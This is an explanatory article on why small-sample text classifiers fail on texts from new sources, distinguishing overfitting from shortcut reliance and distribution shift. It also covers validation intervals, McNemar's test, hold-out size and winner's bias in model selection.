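# Why small-sample text classifiers fail on new texts: overfitting, validation, cross-validation and early stopping

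## How a text classifier is trained, and why small samples are easy to fit

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, praise or complaint, or one author or another. The most common method is still to train the classifier on texts labelled with the correct category, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook. Someone collects the texts, labels each one, and runs a procedure that adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. Alternatives include handwritten rules, which tend to break as the texts change, and prompting a large language model, which needs no training set.

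Labelling texts is slow and expensive, so many projects use only a few hundred, often from one newspaper, one forum or a handful of writers. Classifiers trained on such samples often score well during development and badly on texts from elsewhere. This can happen because the classifier fits chance patterns in a small sample, or because it relies on cues that are real in the source of the training texts but absent outside it. To understand either error, one has to know what a classifier receives as input, which is never the text itself.

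### From text to numbers

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called the text's features, as input. The simplest features are word counts. "I love the movie" becomes a 1 for each of its four words and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary, and word order is lost. A corpus of 200 documents can easily contain 20,000 distinct words, in which case each document becomes a list of 20,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero.

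Words like "the" and "of" have the highest raw counts. TF-IDF weighting (term frequency times inverse document frequency) reduces their influence by multiplying each word's count by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 200 documents, a word that occurs in all of them is multiplied by log(200/200), which is zero, so it drops out. A word that occurs in two is multiplied by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. Software packages vary the formula slightly, but they all give rare words more weight.

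Character n-grams are runs of n consecutive characters. The phrase "the cat" contains five runs of three: "the", "he␣", "e␣c", "␣ca" and "cat", where ␣ stands for the space. These runs are popular for telling authors apart because they capture word endings, punctuation and spacing, but they also capture pieces of topic-specific words. Even 26 letters and a space allow 19,683 different three-character runs.

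Embeddings come from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already processed a very large body of text. BERT is the best-known such model for classification. Its developers trained it by masking words in a text and having it predict each one from the words on both sides. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe this method in a later draft of their textbook. An embedding from the base version of BERT is a list of 768 numbers. No single number has a readable meaning on its own, but texts with similar content tend to get similar embeddings.

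### From numbers to a label

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the intercept. In logistic regression, the most common linear classifier for text, the sigmoid function converts this sum into a probability, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. Jurafsky and Martin work through a film review with six features: three positive words, two negative words, the word "no", three first- or second-person pronouns, no exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the review's length (4.19). With respective weights of 2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7 and an intercept of 0.1, the sum is 0.833 and the probability of a positive review is 0.70.

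Training starts the weights at zero and adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The 0.70 in the example gives a loss of 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. The usual procedure, gradient descent, goes through the examples repeatedly and changes each weight in proportion to the classifier's error on an example multiplied by the feature's value in that example. If a word does not occur in a text, its value is zero, so that text does not change its weight. The weight of a word that occurs in only one training document therefore changes only when the classifier trains on that document.

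Fine-tuning a language model adds a small new layer, in effect a linear classifier, on top of the pretrained network and then trains both on the labelled texts. In BERT, the new layer computes the label from the network's output for a special classification token in the input, as described in *Fine-Tuning BERT for Sequence-Level and Token-Level Applications*, a chapter of an online textbook. The base version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, so training it on 200 texts means fitting more than half a million adjustable parameters per text.

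### Three sets and a few scores

To find out whether training worked, a developer needs texts that were not used in training. Developers usually divide the labelled texts into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set, which Jurafsky and Martin call the development test set or devset, to choose among models or settings, such as word counts or character n-grams. They then measure the chosen model once on the test set. All three sets normally come from the same source, and a score on any texts from that source is a development score, whichever set they are in.

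Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. It misleads when one category is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company that wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A classifier that answers "not about pie" every time has an accuracy of 99.99% and finds nothing. Two other measures expose it. Precision is the share of the texts flagged by the classifier that truly belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's texts that the classifier flags. F1 combines them:

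F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so high recall alone is not enough for a good F1. In the textbook's email example, a system flags 19 messages as urgent, 8 of them correctly, and misses 8 other urgent ones. Precision is 0.42, recall 0.50 and F1 about 0.46. With more than two categories, the result also depends on how the scores are averaged. In the same example, pooling all decisions gives a precision of 0.73, because most of the mail is spam, which the system handles well. Giving the three categories equal weight (macroaveraging) gives 0.60.

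The choice of average comes up often in authorship work, because some writers leave far more text than others. Authorship attribution means deciding which of several candidate authors wrote a text, so each candidate is a category. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author, and a typical feature is the difference between the two texts' counts of some n-gram. A verification system can compare texts by writers who were not in its training set, but an attribution system can only assign a text to one of the candidates it was trained on.

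### Why a small sample of text is easy to fit

Overfitting means fitting patterns in the training texts that arise by chance and do not recur in new texts from the same source. Text classifiers overfit easily because texts have so many features, most of them rare words. In a set of 200 documents, 100 in each of two categories, a word that occurs in exactly five documents and is unrelated to the category has about a 6% chance of occurring in only one category. If the vocabulary contains 1,000 such words, around 59 of them will look like perfect indicators of one category. Jurafsky and Martin note that a feature that happens to occur in only one category gets a very high weight. Regularisation is any penalty or constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could.

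How far this can go is a question with an exact answer, at least for linear classifiers. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a flat boundary can divide a set of points in two. The result usually carries the name of Thomas Cover and the date of a paper that followed in 1965, although the 1964 report credits earlier proofs, going back to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. Each document is a point whose coordinates are its features. For n points and m adjustable weights, counting the intercept as a weight, the number of labellings that a linear classifier can reproduce without error is

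C(n, m) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose m−1) ]

out of 2ⁿ possible labellings. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, roughly that they do not line up in special ways. Four corners of a square make a small test. Two coordinates and an intercept give three weights, and C(4, 3) is 14 out of 16. The two labellings that no straight line can produce are those that pair opposite corners.

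Once there are at least n−1 features, the sum runs over every term and equals 2ⁿ, so a linear classifier can fit every labelling there is. For 200 documents the formula gives these shares:

| Number of features | Share of all labellings that a linear classifier fits perfectly |
|---|---|
| 79 | about 0.2% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 119 | about 99.8% |
| 199 or more | 100% |

A linear classifier can fit half of all possible labelings when there are two documents per weight, which Cover proposed as its natural capacity. An old rule of thumb in pattern recognition, to use at most half as many features as samples, came from the same result, according to *curse of dimensionality*, a post on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps. For 200 documents, that limit is 100 features, and a bag of 20,000 words has 200 times as many. Even a 768-number embedding has more than enough weights to fit any labeling of 200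 documents.

Real documents do not always meet the assumption of general position. If two identical texts have opposite labels, no classifier can label both correctly. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and they show that the capacity then depends on how many independent directions the data span. Form letters assembled from a few dozen stock sentences would therefore be harder to memorise than the size of their vocabulary suggests. This gives little protection against memorisation in ordinary prose. If each of the 200 documents contains one word found in none of the others, perhaps a surname or a misspelling, a classifier can fit any set of labels. It gives each of these words a positive weight if its document belongs to the first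 category and a negative weight if it belongs to the second, and sets every other weight to zero.

### Random labels

Suppose each of the 200 documents is labelled by a coin toss and a linear classifier is trained on the result. Training accuracy can reach 100%, by the argument just given. On new texts labelled the same way, expected accuracy is 50%, because the training labels carry no information about the new ones. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, states the general rule that, with k categories, a model trained on random labels should do no better than 1/k on new data. The generalisation gap is the difference between error on new texts from the training source and error on the training texts, and here it is 50 percentage points.

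Neural networks can also fit random labels, even in much larger samples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in 1,000 categories, after every label had been replaced with a random one. The network still matched the random labels for 95.20% of its training images.

A classifier that fits its training data perfectly may still work well on new texts. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses in its discussion of these experiments that networks of the kind that can memorise random labels reach low error on both training and test images when trained on the true labels. They do nearly as well with all regularisation switched off. A classifier with 100% training accuracy on 200 documents could therefore be excellent or worthless.

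Cover's report helps to explain why. He asked when the training points settle the label of a new point, meaning that every boundary that fits them puts the new point on the same side. With 200 documents and 20,000 features they never do (given general position), because some boundary can fit any labelling of all 201 points. If the labels are random, ambiguity falls slowly even as the sample grows large. For a classifier with many weights, the chance that a new point is ambiguous is practically 1 up to two training points per weight, one half at three per weight and one quarter at five. A 20,000-word classifier would need about 60,000 documents to reach one half. But Cover explicitly left out two things that real classifiers depend on: patterns tend to bunch by category, and training procedures tend to place the boundary midway between the groups. Complaints resemble other complaints, and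 a boundary midway between them and the other documents will usually put the next complaint on the correct side.

### Small samples and narrow samples

A small sample has few texts, while a narrow one has texts from few authors, topics or sources. Two hundred essays by 200 people on 200 subjects are a small sample but not a narrow one. Fifty thousand posts by five members of one forum are a large but narrow sample.

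In *Small Data Explainer*, Hackenberg, Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that the number of observations alone does not determine how much information a dataset holds. Six patients make a small clinical dataset, while six genetically identical mice may be enough for an experiment, because people differ much more from one another. The complexity of the task also matters. Several thousand documents are few for training a specialised language model, but a few dozen patients may be enough for a simple statistical model. They add that a dataset can look large and still hold little information on the question being studied. For example, a registry may be the largest collection of patients with a rare disease and still contain almost no young children with a particular treatment history. They warn that relying on volume in such a case creates "a false sense of evidential security".

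With another 10,000 posts from the same five forum members, most of the accidental words will no longer predict the label, so the generalisation gap shrinks. But the new posts add no information about a sixth writer, and they don't reduce the shift gap, which is the additional error on texts from a different source. The two gaps are especially easy to confuse in verification, where each example is a pair of documents. Two hundred documents by ten authors yield 19,900 pairs, which is a respectable number of training examples, but they all come from the same ten people.

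## Overfitting and out-of-distribution failure are different errors

The generalisation gap and the shift gap add up in a simple way. For any classifier,

target error = training error + generalisation gap + shift gap

where target error is the error on texts from the source in which someone will use the classifier. The equation holds by definition, because the error on new texts from the training source enters the first gap with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. Suppose a classifier labels all its training texts correctly, mislabels 12% of new texts from the same forum and mislabels 35% of texts from another forum. The 35% then consists of no training error, a generalisation gap of 12 points and a shift gap of 23.

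Each of the three terms is reduced in a different way. More features or longer training reduce the training error, which is often zero anyway on a few hundred texts. More texts from the same source, fewer features, regularisation and early stopping can all reduce the generalisation gap, because they limit how much chance patterns in the sample affect the classifier. They have no dependable effect on the shift gap. Reducing that requires texts from more sources, labelled texts from the target, or a way to remove cues that will not carry over. Validation splits and cross-validation only measure error, and on texts from one source they estimate the sum of the training error and the generalisation gap, but not the shift gap.

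A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training source but not in the target source. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that machine-learning papers often describe reliance on a shortcut as overfitting. Using the same term for fitting noise and relying on a shortcut encourages people to treat shortcuts with remedies for noise.

### A topic word and a style cue

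Two authors, A and B, have written equal numbers of texts. In the training source A mostly writes about sailing and B mostly about chess, so the presence or absence of the word "boat" names the right author 95% of the time. A style cue, such as a preference for "while" over "whilst", is right 80% of the time. In the target source both authors write about both subjects equally often. The topic word is now right 50% of the time and the style cue still 80%. Assume that each cue errs equally often for both authors and that the two cues err independently. With enough training texts to close the generalisation gap, the errors are:

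| Rule | Training error | Generalisation gap | Shift gap | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic word | 5% | 0 | 45 points | 50% |
| Style cue | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20% |

A developer who compares the two rules on new texts from the training source will almost always choose the topic word. Its expected accuracy is 95%, against 80% for the style cue, regardless of the validation set's size, and k-fold cross-validation has the same expected result. The style cue scores higher by chance about 4% of the time with 20 validation texts and less than 0.1% of the time with 100, so more data from the training source makes the developer more likely to choose the wrong rule.

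Another criterion would not help, because precision, recall and F1 are also 0.95 for the topic word and 0.80 for the style cue, and the average loss is 0.20 against 0.50. Using both cues would not help either. A logistic regression trained on enough source texts adds or subtracts 2.94 for the topic word, the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, and 1.39 for the style cue. When the cues disagree, the larger weight of the topic word determines the answer, so the combined classifier gives the same answers as the topic word alone and the style cue changes only its confidence. Its average loss is 0.16 in the training source, lower than with either cue alone, but 1.16 in the target, where giving each class a probability of 0.5 would result in a loss of 0.69.

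*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of a harsher case, in which shape still predicted the label in the test but colour was a shortcut. Colour agreed with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p increased from 0.5 to 0.98, training accuracy rose towards 99% and test accuracy fell to 14%. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

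Always distrusting the cue that works best in training would be no safer. In a second target source, the writers might keep to their old subjects while a copy-editor imposes a house style, so that the topic word is right 95% of the time and the style cue 50%. The topic word would then be the better rule, although the style cue was better in the first target and the training source is the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the general result that if two targets are compatible with the same source data but require different predictions, no method that learns from the source alone can guarantee low error on both. The reason to prefer the style cue has to come from outside the data, for instance from knowing that writers change subjects more easily than habits. Topic and style are often entangled in the same way in real authorship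 corpora.

### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of texts that leaves the relation between text and label the same. For example, a film review that praises the acting is positive whether it is one sentence or five paragraphs long, but a classifier trained only on single sentences may fail on the longer reviews. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained BERT models of several sizes on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and tested them on full-length reviews from the website IMDb. They found that the larger models did better on SST-2 but no better on IMDb, and attributed this to the difference in length.

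Under label shift, the categories become more or less common, while the texts within each category stay the same. Suppose A wrote half of the texts in the training source, and a text there with A's style cue has an 80% chance of being by A. If A wrote only 10% of the target texts, that chance falls to 31%. Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to repair. Someone who knows the new proportions can correct a logistic regression by adjusting its intercept, in this case by subtracting 2.20.

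Third, the relation between text and label may change. "Boat" indicates A with 95% probability in the training source but 50% in the target, so no adjustment of the proportions will fix a classifier that relies on it. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls this correlation shift and attributes it to a hidden variable connected with both the feature and the label. In this example, the hidden variable is which author wrote about which topic.

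The boundary between the first and third kinds depends on which features the classifier uses. An expert who reads the whole text might identify the author equally well in both sources, so for that reader only the mix of texts has changed. For a classifier that has only the topic word, the relation between that word and the author has changed. The symptoms can differ too. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), a portrait classifier trained only on people with black hair became less confident on people with grey hair. When hair colour went with gender in training and that pairing was reversed in the test, the classifier's answers reversed.

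### What theory can promise about a new source

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit on target error. For every classifier h in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

Source error is the error on new texts from the training source, so it already includes the training error and the generalisation gap. The other two terms together give an upper bound on the shift gap.

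The divergence d measures how much the two sources differ, based on how often classifiers of that class disagree with each other on texts from each source. For any pair of classifiers, the disagreement rate on source texts can differ from the rate on target texts, and ½d is the largest such difference across all pairs. Computing d requires no labels. In the example, if the class contains the topic rule, the style rule and the reverse of each, ½d is 0.27, because the two cues disagree on 23% of source texts and 50% of target texts.

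With finite samples, the theorem adds a margin for the uncertainty in estimating d, and this margin grows with the complexity of the class. For linear classifiers with 20,000 word features and 200 unlabelled texts from each source, the margin is about 138. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no useful numerical limit for samples like these, although its structure is still informative.

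The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach. The errors sum to 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 for the style cue and 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 for the topic word, so λ is 0.40. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both the source and the target, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that we cannot expect to find a good target classifier by training on the source alone.

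The upper bound on target error is therefore 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.72 for the topic word and 0.87 for the style cue. Both bounds hold, since the true target errors are 0.50 and 0.20, but the topic word has the lower bound even though it does worse on the target. The terms ½d and λ are the same for every classifier in the class, so ranking classifiers by the bound is the same as ranking them by source error.

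A developer also cannot estimate λ without labelled target texts, because λ includes an error rate on the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires at least some labelled target texts. In both target sources in the example, the four combinations of topic word and style cue each occur in a quarter of the texts, so the two sets of unlabelled texts do not differ in the cues the classifier uses. Yet λ is 0.40 where the authors have changed subjects and 0.10 where the copy-editor has changed the style. Unlabelled texts can show that something has changed, but not which cue no longer predicts the label.

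### One hundred BERT models

In the topic-word example, the training source favours the shortcut. A training source can also favour neither a shortcut nor a better rule, in which case chance determines which one the model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much can depend on chance. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, which the researchers had not used in training.

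They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have given 50%.

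D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training source. They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the best model for the source has to use the shortcut, as with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Structural failure should recur in every training run, while underspecification makes the runs differ. HANS shows both patterns. The models differed on the swapped pairs, but none of the 100 exceeded 4% accuracy on passive sentences, where, for example, "the senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "the senators helped the managers".

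The topic-word example becomes underspecified if the style cue is also right 95% of the time in the training source. The two rules then tie on every development score, but the topic-word rule has a target error of 50%, while the style rule has a target error of 5% if its cue stays as reliable. Training more models and keeping the one with the best development score would amount to choosing between the two rules at random.

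Models with the same score can still differ internally. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared the ten McCoy models that did best on the word-overlap pairs with the ten that did worst. The two groups processed MNLI texts in much the same way in BERT's early layers but diverged in roughly the last quarter of the layers. Because the comparison used only MNLI texts, a developer might use it to detect that several runs have learned different rules, but the labelled HANS pairs were needed to tell which group had learned the better rule.

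BERT is old and small by current standards, but later experiments suggest that size alone does not remove the problem. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 inference examples, with three runs for each model. The largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 96.1% (spread 0.1 points) on SNLI, the dataset that supplied its training examples, but only 58.8% (spread 5.6) on HANS. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored 98.0% (spread 0.1) on SNLI and 84.1% (spread 5.1) on MNLI. When the same model trained on MNLI instead, even its MNLI score had a spread of 12 points, which shows that the development score is not always stable with so few examples.

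Three runs are too few to establish a range like McCoy's, and both families are well behind the best models of late 2026. Evidence on larger models is limited, partly because of cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare fine-tuned large models across several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. In one such comparison, described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved scores on a 1,000-item benchmark by about twice the sampling error of 3.4 points. This is a reason for caution about single runs in general, but it doesn't measure the shift gap.

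### When both accuracies rise together

Models that are more accurate on new data from the training source are often more accurate on data from elsewhere too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each model's accuracy on one kind of data against its accuracy on the other. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line once the researchers had stretched both axes near 0% and 100%. Changing the regularisation, training length or number of training examples moved a model along the line but not off it. Where such a line holds, the model with the best development score is also the best choice for the target data, even though a gap between its two accuracies remains.

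Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of when to expect a line. In their model, each category is a round cloud of points, and the shift moves the clouds closer together and displaces them in a random direction independent of the classifier. If the distance between the clouds shrinks to 0.7 times its original value, classifiers with 95% and 80% accuracy fall to roughly 88% and 72%, so they keep their order. In the topic-word example, the order reverses because the shift affects only the cue that the better-scoring classifier uses.

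Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, is one exception in their own data. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate at a new one.

Text datasets vary just as much. *GLUE-X* (2022) tested 21 pretrained language models on eight text classification tasks and found a roughly linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance in most cases, with a strength that depended mainly on the target dataset. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse relation on WildTime-arXiv, a dataset of research papers in which the test papers are more recent than the training papers. The model versions that did best on papers from the training period did not do best on later ones. They also found, in another group's published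 results, an inverse relation on three inference benchmarks with severe shifts and a positive one on question answering, where the shifts were milder.

| Text task | What happens to target accuracy as source accuracy rises | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (question answering), tested on newly collected questions | Rises along a line | Miller and colleagues |
| Eight classification tasks | Usually rises, depending on the target | *GLUE-X* |
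| SST-2 to IMDb (film reviews), larger models | Does not rise | Liu and colleagues |
| MNLI to HANS (inference), 100 runs | Varies widely at the same source accuracy | McCoy and colleagues |
| WildTime-arXiv (research papers) | Often falls | Teney and colleagues |

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations because they compared many kinds of model but too few versions of each, such as versions saved at different points in training.

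The choice of benchmarks may matter even more. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular tests of robustness to shortcuts do not change the shortcut enough to hurt models that rely on it. They show that if a test did, source and target accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Such a correlation would then be evidence that cues from the source data were still useful on the target data. Average accuracy can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found groups of examples within standard target datasets on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the dataset.

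In small text samples, the two errors can also make each other worse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make source and target accuracy negatively correlated. A sample with a few mislabelled documents and a vocabulary of 20,000 words can meet both conditions. To fit the wrong labels, a classifier has to put weight on words that have nothing to do with the category. Those words may reduce accuracy only slightly in the training source, where they are rare, but much more in a target source where they are common.

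A developer therefore needs to measure whether a line holds for a particular corpus, using labelled texts from a source kept out of training. One such source may not be enough. Boglioni and colleagues tested each of their models on seven other inference datasets, and each did poorly on at least one. The same OPT models that scored 86.0% on MNLI scored 49.7% on the PAWS dataset, no better than guessing. After the researchers controlled for source accuracy, success on one target dataset predicted success on another for some models and failure for others.

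## What a single validation split can and cannot show

Many developers have labelled texts from only one source, so they keep whichever model scores best on a validation set from that source. That score can be a poor estimate of the model's accuracy even on other texts from the same source, because the validation set is small and the developer has picked the highest of several scores.

### Sampling error

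Suppose a classifier labels 45 of 50 validation texts correctly. Its observed accuracy is 90%, but another 50 texts from the same source would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that should capture the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), with p = 0.9 and n = 50, gives about 82% to 98%. The formula is unreliable when the observed accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If the classifier labels all 50 texts correctly, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true accuracy is certain to be 100%.

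Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated test sets for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

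Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of texts, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula shifts the estimate towards 50%, especially when n is small. For 45 correct answers out of 50, the centre of the interval is 87.1% and the half-width is 8.5 percentage points.

| Validation texts | 95% interval if 90% of the answers are correct | 95% interval if all the answers are correct |
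|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | 98.1% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% | 99.6% to 100% |

Halving the interval's width requires about four times as many texts. The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, and ten chapters of one novel provide less information than ten chapters from ten novels. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions that came in clusters, such as several about one passage, even the standard correction for clustering gave poor intervals on small sets.

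A narrow interval does not show how accurate a classifier will be on texts from other sources. With 1,000 validation texts, the interval for the accuracy of the topic word "boat" in the sailing-and-chess example would be about 93.5% to 96.2%, although the word's accuracy in the target source is 50%.

McNemar's test compares two classifiers on the same texts, using only the texts that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose one classifier gets 45 of 50 texts right and the other 42, with five texts that only the first gets right and two that only the second does. If the two were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that got any of these seven texts right, and the first would get five or more of them 23% of the time. A lead of three texts is therefore weak evidence that the first is better. Even if one classifier were right every time the two disagreed, they would have to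 disagree on at least five texts for that probability to fall below 5%.

### How many texts to hold out

A larger validation set gives a more precise score but leaves fewer texts for training. With 200 texts and a true accuracy of 90%, a validation set of 20 leaves 180 for training, but the score has a standard error of 6.7 points. A validation set of 100 lowers the standard error to 3.0 points but leaves only 100 texts for training.

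Beatty, Kochis and Bloodgood (2019), in *The Use of Unlabeled Data versus Labeled Data for Stopping Active Learning*, found this trade-off in text classification. In active learning, the classifier picks which texts people label next. When they let it pick from the 500 validation texts as well, it did better on a separate test set, because it could train on useful examples that would otherwise have been held out. But the validation score then tracked the test score less closely.

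McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, turn the trade into a formula for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a category. They choose the hold-out size m that minimises

E(m) + 4σ²E(m)/m

E(m) is the model's expected squared error minus σ², the error that no model could avoid. E(m) tends to rise with m because the model has fewer cases to learn from. The second term, the variance of the measured error, falls as m grows. A developer measures the error at a few split sizes, fits a curve through the results, assumes a value for σ² and looks for the minimum.

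For a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, the best hold-out size for linear regression was 16 patients when σ² was set to 0.01, 46 when it was set to 0.1 and 133 when it was set to 1. For a larger dataset on the age of abalone, a shellfish, the best size ranged from 221 to 951 of 4,177 cases. A random forest, a more flexible model that needs more training data, did best on the abalone data with a hold-out of 143 to 450. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that no split size is best for all data and models. The best size also depends on σ², which the developer usually has to assume.

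These sizes do not carry over directly to text classifiers. The formula uses squared error rather than accuracy, and it leaves out the noise in individual test outcomes. A developer cannot subtract that noise from a real validation score, so real scores are less certain than the formula implies. The size needed also depends on the purpose of the split. Twenty texts may be enough to reject a classifier that is no better than guessing, but not to choose between two that differ by three points.

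### Why the best score is too high

Winner's bias is the amount by which the best of several noisy scores overstates the winner's true performance. It arises even if every score is correct on average, because a classifier that scores too high by chance on the validation texts is more likely to win.

The simplest case has M candidates with the same true accuracy. Each score equals that accuracy plus an independent, normally distributed error Z with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For two candidates, the higher error is

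max(Z₁, Z₂) = (Z₁ + Z₂)/2 + |Z₁ − Z₂|/2

The first term averages zero. The difference Z₁ − Z₂ has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The second term therefore averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

For M candidates, the highest error is below x only if all M errors are, which has probability Φ(x/σ)^M, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the highest error is then σ × e(M), with

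e(M) = ∫ x × M × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

where φ is the normal density. The table applies this to candidates with a true accuracy of 90%.

| Candidates | e(M) | Bias with 50 texts | With 200 texts | With 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 points | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The normal curve slightly exaggerates the bias in small validation sets, since no score can exceed 100%. An exact calculation for ten candidates and 50 texts gives 6.0 points instead of 6.5. Ten candidates is not many, since combining three feature sets with three regularisation strengths already makes nine. The bias is smaller if one candidate is clearly better than the rest, because it will then usually score highest through quality rather than luck.

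Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, give limits that hold for noise of any shape. If V is the sum of the variances of the M scores, the bias is at most c√V, where c depends on how the errors are related:

| Relation between the errors | c | Limit for ten candidates, 50 texts, 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
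| Any | √((M−1)/M) | 12.7 points |
| No two negatively correlated | (M−1)/M | 12.1 |
| Independent | √((M−1)/(2M)) | 9.0 |
| Independent with identical distributions | (M−1)/√(M(2M−1)) | 8.8 |

Only the second and third limits are new. All four are sharp, meaning that the highest error averages exactly c√V for some noise distribution, so lowering them would require further assumptions. A developer can compute the limit from scores they already have, but it is a worst case and typically well above the actual bias.

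Viakhirev and colleagues also measured the bias in nine realistic selection problems. In four, the candidates were eight ways of running one 7-billion-parameter language model, with or without worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and random sampling of words. In the other five, they were small classifiers for handwritten digits, tumours and wines. Each candidate answered a large pool of items, and the researchers treated its accuracy on the whole pool as its true accuracy. They then drew small samples from the pool 20,000 times, each time picking the best-scoring of eight candidates and comparing its score on the sample with its true accuracy.

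When all eight candidates shared 64 items, the best score was too high by 0.8 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the problem. When the same 64-item budget was split so that each candidate had eight items of its own, the best score was too high by 2.1 to 18.9 points. Both of the highest figures come from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The choice of candidate was less affected than the score. On MMLU-Pro, the winner's true accuracy was below the best candidate's by 0.4 points with shared items and 2.5 points with separate ones.

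Sharing items helps partly because each candidate is scored on eight times as many items, which cuts the standard deviation of its score by a factor of about 2.8. The errors also partly cancel, because a sample with many hard items lowers every candidate's score, and an error common to all of them doesn't change which one scores highest. If the errors are normally distributed and every pair has correlation ρ, the bias shrinks to σ × e(M) × √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. A developer who scores each candidate on a different random split loses some of this cancellation. The common error still moves the winning score up or down, so sharing items does not narrow the Wilson interval.

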